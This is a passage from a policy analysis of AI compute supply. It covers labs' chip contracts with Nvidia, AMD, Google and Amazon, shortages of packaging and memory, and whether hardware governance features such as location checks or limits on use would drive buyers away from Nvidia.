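| Nov 2025 | Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia | Nvidia GPUs | $30bn at first; now at least $44.9bn | Nov 2026 to June 2033 | Just starting |
| Nov 2025, expanded Feb 2026 | OpenAI, Amazon | Nvidia GPUs, then Trainium | $38bn, then $100bn more with 2 GW of Trainium | Seven years, then eight | Not published |
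| Feb 2026 | Meta, Nvidia | Blackwell and Rubin | "Millions" of GPUs | Several years | Not published |
| Feb 2026 | Meta, AMD | Custom chip based on the MI450 | Up to 6 GW | From the second half of 2026 | Early systems, in testing |
| May to Oct 2026 | Anthropic, SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5bn | Through 2029, with 90-day exits | Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, AMD | MI450 series | Up to 2 GW | From the first half of 2027 | First racks, and some older MI355X chips |

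The figures for the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, as summarised in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The investment site inter.capital gives the power figures for the Amazon deal and the later TPU deal. The 1.1 gigawatts in Indiana comes from dividing Epoch AI's estimate of 818,000 H100e for the campus by its figure of 754 H100e per megawatt for Trainium2.

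Most of the announced capacity doesn't exist yet. AMD has signed deals with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic for up to 14 gigawatts. In November 2026 its chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that AMD had begun volume shipments of the MI455X, a chip in the MI450 series, and that all three customers had their first racks online. AMD's customers plan to deploy roughly 3 gigawatts in 2027, about a fifth of those 14, according to Kovar (2026) in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. Citing Reuters, 박 (2026) reported in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* that Meta was still testing early systems.

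Most of Anthropic's commitments also lie in the future. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, with about 8 per cent due in the year after September 2026. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that, by the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

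Some announced deals never become contracts. In September 2025 OpenAI and Nvidia signed a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed them. Five months later Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI instead. OpenAI said at the time that it would use 2 gigawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems for training and 3 gigawatts for inference.

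### What it costs to walk away

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon set minimum spending levels. If Anthropic spends less, it pays the difference, so it saves nothing by leaving the chips idle. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The Microsoft contract is almost as strict, but lets Anthropic drop any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. If sales fell, Anthropic could hardly afford to pay for TPUs and Trainium chips without using them.

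Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which supplies Nvidia GPUs, is much easier to leave than its deals with Google and Amazon. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two agreements that either side can end on 90 days' notice. Notice can be given from January 2027 for one and March 2027 for the other, so Anthropic could be out of both by the end of May. On balance, Anthropic's contracts make it easier to leave Nvidia than to leave Nvidia's rivals. If governance features made Nvidia chips unattractive, Anthropic could drop one of its largest Nvidia suppliers within months, whereas it owes Google and Amazon money for years.

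Anthropic would find it harder to replace SpaceX's capacity than to cancel it. At full delivery, SpaceX's chips will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as the roughly $3.3 billion a month it spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, points out that the SpaceX agreements could end before the replacement capacity arrives. Some $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on its suppliers' financing, buildings or approvals, or carry termination rights, and Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's chips would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. The SpaceX deal has since grown to about two and a half times its June size, so the move would probably cost more now.

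AMD's deal with OpenAI rewards OpenAI for deploying its chips. OpenAI (2025) describes a warrant, or right to buy, for up to 160 million AMD shares, at a price of one cent each according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*. OpenAI can buy the first batch when it deploys the first gigawatt of chips, and the last only if it deploys all six gigawatts and AMD's share price reaches $600. At that price, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion.

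The warrant is in effect a rebate on the chips. It also depends on OpenAI reaching the technical milestones needed to run AMD's chips at scale, so AMD is helping to pay for porting the software to them. OpenAI would lose the remaining shares if it stopped after one gigawatt, but the announcement mentions no minimum payment. Rallies' *AMD Partners with Meta on 6GW GPU Deployment, Issues 160M-Share Warrants* reports a similar warrant for Meta.

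Suppliers also finance their customers directly, and Anthropic has taken money from nearly all of its own:

- Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion when Anthropic made its Azure commitment, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.
- Amazon invested $5 billion in April 2026 and may add $20 billion if Anthropic meets certain milestones.
- AMD committed up to $5 billion alongside its July 2026 deal.
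- Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent as debt at 9 per cent interest, which adds to the balance instead of falling due in cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

This money makes a chip's list price a poor guide to what a lab pays. Nvidia can also use it to keep a customer that is thinking of leaving, without cutting prices for everyone else.

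### TPUs in other companies' data centres

Until recently, a lab that wanted many TPUs had to rent them in Google's data centres. That began to change with Anthropic's October 2025 agreement for up to a million TPUs. In December 2025, Broadcom said Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of complete TPU racks from it.

The deals then grew. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a loan of about $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging for a company set up to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. The reported sites were in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Broadcom would cover part of the lenders' loss if the chips were worth less than expected at the end of the lease.

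Anthropic calls its programme for setting up its own data centres Anthropic Direct. Outside partners find the land, power and buildings and run the sites, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity for $125.2 billion over five years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In its filing, Anthropic says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both its suppliers and its competitors. They could put their own computing needs first, and could learn about Anthropic's plans from what it buys.

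A lab can now use TPUs without depending on Google to run the data centre, which makes the TPU a more direct rival to Nvidia's GPUs. It also means a government could no longer rely on Google alone to report large TPU customers. For TPUs outside Google's data centres, it would have to ask whoever owns the chips or runs the site. So far that is manageable, because the known deals are few and very large.

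Google still supplies Anthropic on a huge scale. On top of the $121.3 billion minimum, Anthropic has agreed to take more TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion.

Other labs have been more cautious about TPUs. The Information reported in February 2026 that Meta had agreed to rent them from Google. OpenAI signed a cloud agreement with Google in 2025 but said that summer it was only testing TPUs and had no plans to use them at scale.

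### Switching or bargaining?

A lab prepared to leave Nvidia would be committed to paying for other chips whether or not it used them, have many of them running, and train its models on them. If it could cancel its deals at little cost, had deployed few of the chips, and kept its largest training runs on Nvidia chips, that would suggest it mainly wanted better terms from Nvidia.

Anthropic fits the first description. The filing and its earlier draft allow a rough split of its commitments by chip. Google and Amazon account for $231.3 billion, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the TPUs that Broadcom supplies at more than $160 billion. The commitments for Nvidia chips are with SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion), Microsoft ($44.9 billion) and the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda (up to $86 billion). Nvidia's share is then about 39 per cent, or 25 per cent without the SpaceX agreements. These shares are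 approximate because Google and Amazon also rent out Nvidia chips, and a dollar buys less computation on Nvidia's chips than on TPUs.

Anthropic's use of its chips also suggests that it doesn't rely on Nvidia for its hardest training. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers took less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026. If Nvidia chips made up about 27 per cent of its capacity at the start of the year, as the central estimate suggests, much of the research must have run on TPUs and Trainium. Techopedia reported that when Anthropic gained access to Colossus, its head of compute, Tom Brown, announced that it would run inference there. A lab that relied on Nvidia for its hardest training would be more likely to use Colossus's Nvidia chips for training and run inference on its other chips.

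Anthropic has also spent years on software that assigns each job to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia or AMD chips, so it has already done much of the engineering work that switching requires. Converge Digest reports that Anthropic's AMD chips are meant for training as well as inference. AMD (2026) says the two companies will use Claude to tune Anthropic's programs for AMD's chips and to speed up work on ROCm.

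Even so, Anthropic's use of Nvidia chips is growing. SpaceX had working chips available when Anthropic needed them, and judging by the price, availability probably mattered more than cost. Anthropic could train a frontier model without Nvidia, but giving up Nvidia chips in early 2027 would leave it with much less computing capacity to serve its customers.

The evidence favours bargaining as the explanation for OpenAI's deals, at least for training. OpenAI used Nvidia processors for GPT-6 Astra and has set aside 2 gigawatts of Nvidia's newest systems for training. It planned to use its first AMD chips for inference. Reuters reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's own chip could train models but would at first mainly run them. OpenAI is now choosing the hardware to surround that chip, and Su said that AMD processors will manage the chip's first systems.

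OpenAI also seems to have gained a lot from having alternatives. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that competition from TPUs had cut the cost of OpenAI's Nvidia fleet by about 30 per cent before OpenAI had deployed any TPUs. They counted Nvidia's investment in OpenAI as a discount, so the figure depends on how much of that money one regards as a price cut. OpenAI probably also means to serve many of its users on non-Nvidia chips, since 18 gigawatts is a lot to sign for just to get a discount, and the warrant pays out only when chips are in use.

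There is less evidence about Meta, but it supports the same conclusion. According to AMD (2026), Meta will get a GPU customised for its workloads, which suggests a serious plan to use it. However, Meta agreed to buy millions of Nvidia GPUs in the same month, has not published a large training run on AMD hardware, and was still testing AMD's new racks in November. Meta has probably done the work of moving some of its inference and its recommendation systems off Nvidia chips, but not its largest training runs.

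SpaceXAI trains on Nvidia chips and rents more of them to Anthropic, so nothing in these agreements suggests that it is preparing to stop using Nvidia chips. Google DeepMind's main models already run on TPUs, so it doesn't need to switch.

A lab that signs a chip deal for bargaining power can also use it to avoid a rule. If governance features on Nvidia chips threatened to restrict OpenAI's training, it could move inference onto those chips and train on its AMD chips instead. A training run would need about a third of a gigawatt of AMD chips in one well-connected cluster, and training software that works at that scale. The first gigawatt of AMD chips would in theory be more than enough, but OpenAI has not said when it will finish installing them, and getting a frontier run to work on them could take months longer. So a rule that took effect in early 2027 would probably constrain OpenAI's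 largest runs, but one that took effect in 2028 might not.

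## Would shortages of packaging and memory stop buyers from leaving Nvidia?

Shortages of packaging and memory will probably keep Nvidia's rivals from taking much of its business until about the end of 2027. But a frontier training run needs so few chips that the shortages would hardly slow a single lab that wanted to train without Nvidia's chips. The shortages also protect Nvidia's market share only while it keeps buying packaging and memory, because its American rivals use the same suppliers and could buy whatever it gave up.

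### How an AI chip is put together

An advanced AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across and cuts them out. Memory makers stack memory dies, usually 8 or 12 high, to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In a process called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), TSMC then mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with dense wiring. It fixes the interposer to a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the package to the rest of the server.

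The HBM must arrive before packaging starts, so a memory shortage delays the packaging of finished logic dies. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. The wafer itself typically takes three months or more to make. Even a rival with a guaranteed place in every queue would therefore need five or six months to turn a new order into chips.

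Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on the same few suppliers for advanced chips, packaging and memory. TSMC has roughly 90 per cent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips and nearly all the capacity for CoWoS packaging. Broadcom orders Google's TPUs from TSMC. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large volumes.

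Packaging and memory were scarcer than logic wafers in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90 per cent of the world's HBM by value, but only about 10 per cent of advanced logic wafers. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers, the most advanced kind then in AI chips, than all four together. Logic supply has since tightened. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of 3- and 2-nanometre capacity as well as packaging. An AI chip designer can still try to outbid a phone maker for logic wafers, but any extra packaging or HBM would mostly have to come from another AI chip designer's share.

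### Who has the packaging

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures come from analysts and the trade press. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, while AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000, citing a Taiwanese report. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) describes its 2027 figure as market talk.

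| Date | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–130,000 |
| During 2027 | At least 200,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

In 2025 Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers, or 59 per cent of the supply. Google used about 81,000 and AMD about 55,000. Subtracting these three figures from Epoch AI's total for the four designers leaves about 48,000 for Amazon.

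Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DigiTimes report that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's packaging output. If capacity grew steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC would package 1.2 million in the year, and Nvidia's booking would be about 70 per cent of them. If capacity grew from 70,000 to only 100,000 a month, Nvidia's booking would leave about 195,000 wafers for everyone else, only slightly more than Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025. Other buyers probably received more than that, because TPU shipments have grown so fast, so either TSMC has more capacity or Nvidia received less than it booked.

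Nvidia's share of TSMC's advanced packaging may fall in 2027. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to gain at Nvidia's expense. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* puts AMD at roughly a fifth of demand. If TSMC packages about 2 million wafers that year, AMD would get around 400,000, more than Nvidia used in 2025. Some of these wafers are for AMD's server processors, though, so its output of AI chips will grow less than its packaging supply.

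### How far ahead the memory is sold

Memory has become at least as scarce as packaging. The four designers' share of CoWoS capacity peaked at 99 per cent in early 2025, then fell to about 85 per cent as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, partly because Nvidia put more of it on each chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, and a B300, the later version of Blackwell, has 288.

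SK Hynix told investors in October 2026 that it had effectively sold all its HBM and DRAM (computers' ordinary working memory) through 2029. Customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply, according to 권 and 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. The company has long-term contracts with 14 customers, usually for five years and backed by deposits. Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and expects memory to stay tight in 2028, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*.

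SK Hynix's signed contracts cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The claim that its memory is sold through 2029 also depends on purchases it is still negotiating. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*, reports that the company wants to keep the uncontracted part flexible so that it can respond to the market. HBM for 2027 is more firmly committed, because SK Hynix has already agreed volumes and prices. From 2028, a rival that offered more money could probably still get some of the memory.

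SK Hynix says its 14 customers include the large cloud companies, some of which design their own AI chips. Even if its order book is full, its long-term contracts could therefore secure memory for TPUs and Trainium chips as well as for Nvidia's chips.

### Moving a tenth or a third of Nvidia's output

Suppose buyers wanted to move a fraction *f* of Nvidia's yearly output to Google, AMD and Amazon. If the replacement chips needed the same amount of packaging and memory, the three rivals' combined allocation of each component would have to grow by

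*f* × *N* / *R*,

where *N* is what Nvidia uses and *R* is what the rivals use together. The most recent year with estimates for every designer is 2025. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's HBM purchases that year at $24.3 billion in a market of $35 billion, and the rivals' combined share at about 21 per cent, or $7.4 billion.

| Component | Nvidia | Three rivals together | Growth needed to take a tenth | Growth needed to take a third |
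|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers | 377,000 | 184,000 | 20% | 68% |
| HBM | $24.3 billion | $7.4 billion | 33% | 110% |

Rivals would need this growth on top of whatever they need to keep up with existing customers. If the whole third went to AMD, AMD's packaging allocation alone would have to more than triple.

The memory figure also depends on which rival gains the work. A TPUv7 has 192 gigabytes of HBM, or about 83 per H100e of speed, while a B300 has about 115 per H100e. If all the work went to TPUv7s, the rivals' memory would have to grow by about 80 per cent instead of 110. If it all went to Trainium2s, which have about 144 gigabytes per H100e, the rivals' memory would have to grow by nearly 140 per cent.

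It looks feasible for rivals to replace a tenth of Nvidia's supply within a year, at least if they planned for it. Replacing a third would be very hard, mainly because of memory. TSMC would package roughly 800,000 more wafers in 2027 than in 2026 if its capacity rose steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 a month. A third of Nvidia's 2026 booking is about 275,000 wafers, so rivals would need about a third of the new capacity on top of what they were already going to get. There is no comparable pool of uncommitted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 2027. SK Hynix's newest factory reaches full output at the end of 2026, and Samsung says it takes time to build a factory, install equipment and start production.

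Chip designers can build more accelerators from a limited memory supply by putting less memory in each one. 董, in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that some customers are moving from 12-layer memory stacks to 8-layer ones, and that SK Hynix gave this as the reason. Nvidia's rivals could do the same, although they would then need more chips to hold the same model.

A chip designer can also grow very fast when it pays for priority. Nvidia's HBM purchases nearly tripled in 2025, while the overall HBM market doubled.

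### What happens if Nvidia's orders fall

The worked example assumes that Nvidia would give up some of its supply of packaging and memory. It would not have to if only a few customers left, because other buyers would take the chips those customers had turned down. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for its latest quarter, up 110 per cent in a year, which suggests that it can sell nearly everything it makes. In a shortage this severe, Nvidia's share of new chips depends more on how much packaging and memory it has secured than on how many buyers prefer its products.

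That protects Nvidia's average share but does little to stop a particular lab from leaving. A lab that disliked the governance features could outbid other customers for TPUs or AMD chips, and those customers could buy the Nvidia chips it gave up. The world's mix of chips would stay the same while the largest training run moved to chips without the features. A run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 220,000 H100 equivalents for 90 days, around a twentieth of what Google, AMD and Amazon sold in 2025. At those companies' average computing power per wafer that year, TSMC could package the chips for this run with about 9,000 wafers, less than three days of its 2026 output. OpenAI has already arranged to buy chips from AMD.

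If so many buyers left that Nvidia couldn't sell all its chips, TSMC and the memory makers would have unused capacity, and because of the shortage, rivals would be waiting to use it. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that the company did not intend to leave business to others, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and their customers, and sends teams to check that American data centres will have buildings and power for the chips. It would therefore probably see a large move away from Nvidia before the orders changed.

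Something similar has happened with memory. Chinese companies bought heavily in late 2024, before the United States restricted HBM exports to China that December. HBM purchases by buyers other than the four American designers fell from about $2.65 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $0.94 billion in the next. The four designers' purchases rose by about $0.7 billion, even though the whole market shrank. This is an imperfect test, though, because much of China's stockpile was an older kind of HBM that the newest American chips don't use.

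Several things would delay a transfer from Nvidia to its rivals.

Nvidia had committed $160 billion to memory purchases as of August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. That is more than six times what it spent on HBM in 2025, though memory prices have risen since. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion by November. Nvidia is also paying for extra substrate production at Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. If it has to pay for components whether or not it uses them, it would rather build the chips and sell them at a discount. It could afford a discount, since Epoch AI estimated that a B200, the first main Blackwell chip, cost about $6,400 to make and brought in more than $30,000. A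 price cut might keep many customers who object to a governance feature.

The packaging lines also differ. Most chips used to be packaged with CoWoS-S, which has one large silicon interposer. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which connects the dies through small silicon bridges and can support bigger packages. In mid-2025, CoWoS-S capacity had some slack while CoWoS-L was still short. TPUs, Trainium and AMD's chips of that period used CoWoS-S, so they could not simply have taken over a Blackwell line. This obstacle is getting smaller, since DIGITIMES forecast that CoWoS-L would make up 75 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS output by the end of 2026, with AMD and Meta among its users.

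Logic wafers have a similar problem. Blackwell uses TSMC's 5-nanometre family, while the TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 series use 3-nanometre wafers. Cancelled Blackwell orders would free capacity that those rival chips don't use, though TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work. Cancelled orders for Rubin, which uses 3-nanometre wafers, would help rivals more directly.

Each memory maker must also qualify its HBM for a particular designer's chip by showing that the stacks run reliably in it at the required speed. Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E took about 18 months to pass Nvidia's tests, according to Korean press reports in 2025, while AMD was already using it. Stacks made for Nvidia might therefore need further tests before Google or Amazon could use them. For chips already in production, rivals have qualified suppliers and would only need larger deliveries.

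Chip design takes longest, typically two to three years from the first plans to volume production. This delay matters little here, because AMD, Google and Amazon could order more of the chips they already make. But it would stop a lab from responding to a new rule by developing its own chip, unless the lab had started years earlier, as OpenAI did.

These delays suggest that rivals could start using freed capacity within about six months for existing designs, but would need a year or more where packaging lines had to change. New packaging equipment alone takes seven to nine months to arrive.

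### Packaging outside TSMC, and China's own supply chain

The main alternative to CoWoS is Intel's EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using a large interposer. Wccftech reports that Google will use it for a future TPU, and Live in the Future, a less established site, says Amazon, SK Hynix and the chip designer MediaTek are among the companies testing it. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and the cloud companies are looking for packaging at Amkor and UMC. In July 2026, Wei answered a question about competition from EMIB by calling CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

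Intel could reduce Nvidia's control over packaging supply without anyone cancelling an Nvidia order. But designers have to develop a chip's package for EMIB, Intel's packaging technology, so it helps future chips more than current ones. Intel also doesn't make HBM, and a TPU in an Intel package would usually still contain TSMC's logic dies. Samsung makes both logic and memory and has begun installing equipment at its new factory in Texas, but moving a chip to Samsung's process would require a new design.

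China's position is different because Huawei can't use TSMC's advanced lines, so its supply of packaging doesn't depend on Nvidia's orders. Memory is probably a tighter limit. Epoch AI cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024 alone. That would be enough for about 1.75 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, which use four stacks each, or half as many of a model that needs eight. Once that stock runs out, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory or on what Chinese manufacturers can make. A Chinese developer that avoided Nvidia because of governance features would therefore also face a shortage, but that shortage would depend on export controls and Chinese factories rather than on Nvidia.

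### How long the shortage protects an Nvidia-only measure

If the goal is to cover as many chips as possible, shortages strongly protect a Nvidia-only measure through 2027 by limiting buyers' ability to switch. Rivals can't easily get more high-bandwidth memory for that year, and most of TSMC's new 3-nanometre factories will contribute little before 2028. One in Tainan starts production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter. Another in Tainan and one in Japan follow in 2028.

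The protection gets weaker in 2028, even if memory is still short. SK Hynix expects shortages to last through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). But a general shortage limits how many AI chips the world can make, and does little to determine how many of them are Nvidia's. By 2028, rivals will have had time to sign memory contracts, reserve some of TSMC's new packaging lines and bring chips to Intel. They could start before a rule took effect, so a government that announced an Nvidia-only rule two years ahead would lose much of the protection.

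That timing favours software over new hardware. Nvidia can extend Fleet Intelligence, or perhaps change its firmware, while its rivals are still short of parts. Petrie and Aarne estimate that features that need redesigned chips would not become standard in frontier work until 2030 at the earliest.

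## Would governance features push buyers toward Nvidia's rivals?

Location checks would probably push few buyers away from Nvidia, because they cost little and most buyers don't mind revealing where their chips are. Limits on use could drive away the frontier labs, which would lose the most if someone blocked a training run and can best afford to switch. Workload reports would push away more buyers than location checks but fewer than limits on use, depending on how much they reveal. China has already turned away most of the Nvidia chips it could lawfully buy, but mainly to protect its own chip industry.

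### When a buyer would leave

A buyer has reason to leave Nvidia when

*F* > *S* + *D*.

Here *F* is the expected cost of the governance feature, *S* is the one-off cost of switching, and *D* is what the buyer loses in price or performance by using another designer's chips. If the other chips are better value, *D* is negative.

The cost of the feature has several parts:

*F* = *M* + *q* × *L* + *T*,

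where *M* is money and lost speed, *q* is the chance that the feature cuts off the buyer's access, *L* is the loss if that happens, and *T* is the cost of distrust, such as customers who refuse to put their data on monitored chips. Only the extra risk counts in *q*. Washington can stop exports of AMD's chips as easily as Nvidia's, so a foreign buyer doesn't escape that risk by switching.

In the earlier example, a frontier lab moves work worth $4.1 billion a year. If rival chips would do the same work for the same money, *D* is zero and switching would cost about $1.3 billion, including three months of idle chips. Spread over three years, that is about 11 per cent of the yearly bill for the work. Leaving would be worthwhile only if the feature cost the lab at least that much each year.

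A location check would cost far less. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia would need a firmware update costing under $1 million and 100 to 500 trusted servers costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million is only about 0.003 per cent of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Audits and legal work would add to the cost, but hardly enough to change a chip's price. If workload reporting slowed the chips by 1 per cent, the lab would lose about $41 million a year, roughly a tenth of the loss that would justify leaving Nvidia.

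Limits on use are different because *L* can be very large. If a blocked training run would cost the lab $5 billion in delay and lost sales, a 9 per cent chance of a block each year would be enough to make it leave. With a $20 billion loss, a 2 per cent chance would be enough. These figures are illustrative. No lab could estimate the chance precisely, so its decision would depend largely on how much it trusted whoever controlled the limit.

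The price of rival chips can matter more than governance features. The estimated 22 per cent saving on TPUs would give the same lab reason to switch even if Nvidia's chips had no such features, but shortages will often prevent it from getting enough TPUs through 2027.

### Four buyers

The likely results differ by buyer:

| Buyer | Location check | Workload report | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
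| US lab | Stays | Mostly stays, but may move its most secret work | Moves its largest runs if it expects a block |
| Hyperscaler | Stays | Stays, but offers other chips to worried customers | Buys more chips from rivals or designs more of its own |
| Foreign neocloud | Stays, and may gain easier access | Depends on its customers | Looks for alternatives, but finds few |
| Chinese firm | Would usually buy, if Beijing let it | Beijing would probably object | Beijing would almost certainly object |

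**A US lab** usually trains in large, well-known data centres, so a location report reveals little. A workload report could reveal when a lab is training, how large the run is and perhaps something about the model's design. Most labs could probably accept a report that contained only a total, as in Petrie and Aarne's design. If Nvidia or a government could see more, a lab might keep serving users on Nvidia chips but move its most secret training to a rival's. A limit on use would give it a much stronger motive to do the same.

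**Hyperscalers** rent chips to banks, hospitals and foreign governments as well as to AI labs. They could therefore lose customers over a workload report even if they had no objection to it themselves. Google could offer those customers its TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips, and both could make money from the switch. Microsoft and Oracle depend more on Nvidia, though both also buy from AMD. A remote block would worry all of them, since a mistake could stop the work of thousands of customers at once.

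**A foreign neocloud** that changed chips would leave its customers to rewrite their training software. Many of them are small companies that rely on CUDA, so it could lose them by dropping Nvidia. AMD's advanced chips need the same US export licences as Nvidia's. Huawei's are scarce outside China, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using its Ascend chips could violate American export controls. For a neocloud in a country that the US government suspects of diverting chips, *F* may be negative, because a location check could help it get a licence.

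A Chinese firm may badly want Nvidia chips but be unable to buy them, because its government decides what it can import. So *F* can be very different for the firm and the government.

### The industry's case against mandatory features

The Chip Security Act has prompted most of the public argument over trust. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a technology trade association, argues that a mandate would make American chips look like instruments of the US government. He says friendly countries would turn to other suppliers, and Chinese companies would advertise their own chips as free of tracking. Flynn thinks a requirement to report workloads would make these problems worse.

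Flynn calls foreign customers' existing worries about American technology "unfounded", but a buyer's belief that the US government can watch its chips raises *T* whether or not it is true. The evidence is weaker than the reasoning, because Flynn's examples are countries that are replacing American software with open-source alternatives or banning some American programs from government use, and software is much easier to replace than a supplier of 100,000 AI chips.

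A closer comparison, from CSIS, is the American F-35 fighter. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying it, partly because they worry about US control through its software. They also worried about the price and wanted more strategic independence, so the case doesn't show how much the software alone mattered. But it suggests that even close allies will consider a costly alternative when they fear losing the use of what they buy.

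CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that weak verification also drives customers away. If the United States can't tell where its chips go, it has to restrict sales to whole regions or accept smuggling. Broad restrictions give those regions a reason to invest in Chinese technology, whereas reliable location reports would let American companies sell to more of them. This is a good answer for buyers that would otherwise be refused a licence, but a weaker one for a Japanese or German company that can already buy what it wants, since the feature would add a little risk but no new access.

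Both arguments concern rules for all American designers. If only Nvidia's chips had the feature, a distrustful customer could buy from AMD or rent TPUs from Google. That would harm American industry less than a move to Huawei, but it would harm the governance scheme more because switching would be easier. AMD could also advertise its chips as free of tracking, as a Chinese company could.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, argues that tracking would make the chips less secure. Nvidia sells the same models abroad and to American hospitals, power companies and military contractors. An attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism could locate those customers' chips or disrupt them. Old chips might keep the flaw for years after Nvidia fixed it in new ones. The group also expects extra components and processing to slow the chips down.

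The CAIS Action Fund answers that location verification can use the channels Nvidia already has for attestation. It would need a software update but no new hardware, and the software could not access or stop the customer's work. It would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) also reports that software experts think Nvidia could build such a check without weakening security.

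That answers most of the complaint about speed and hardware, at least for location checks. Security is harder to guarantee, because attackers can target any program that communicates with an outside server. But data-centre operators already run many such programs, including ones that monitor temperature and power use. A location tool that can only read data should add only a little to the risk they already face.

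The CAIS Action Fund also used Nvidia's 2025 statement against backdoors and kill switches to defend the bill. Nvidia had said that software the user controls is not a backdoor, and the Fund argued that the user would control the location software. This argument is somewhat weaker now that Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

### What the bill rules out

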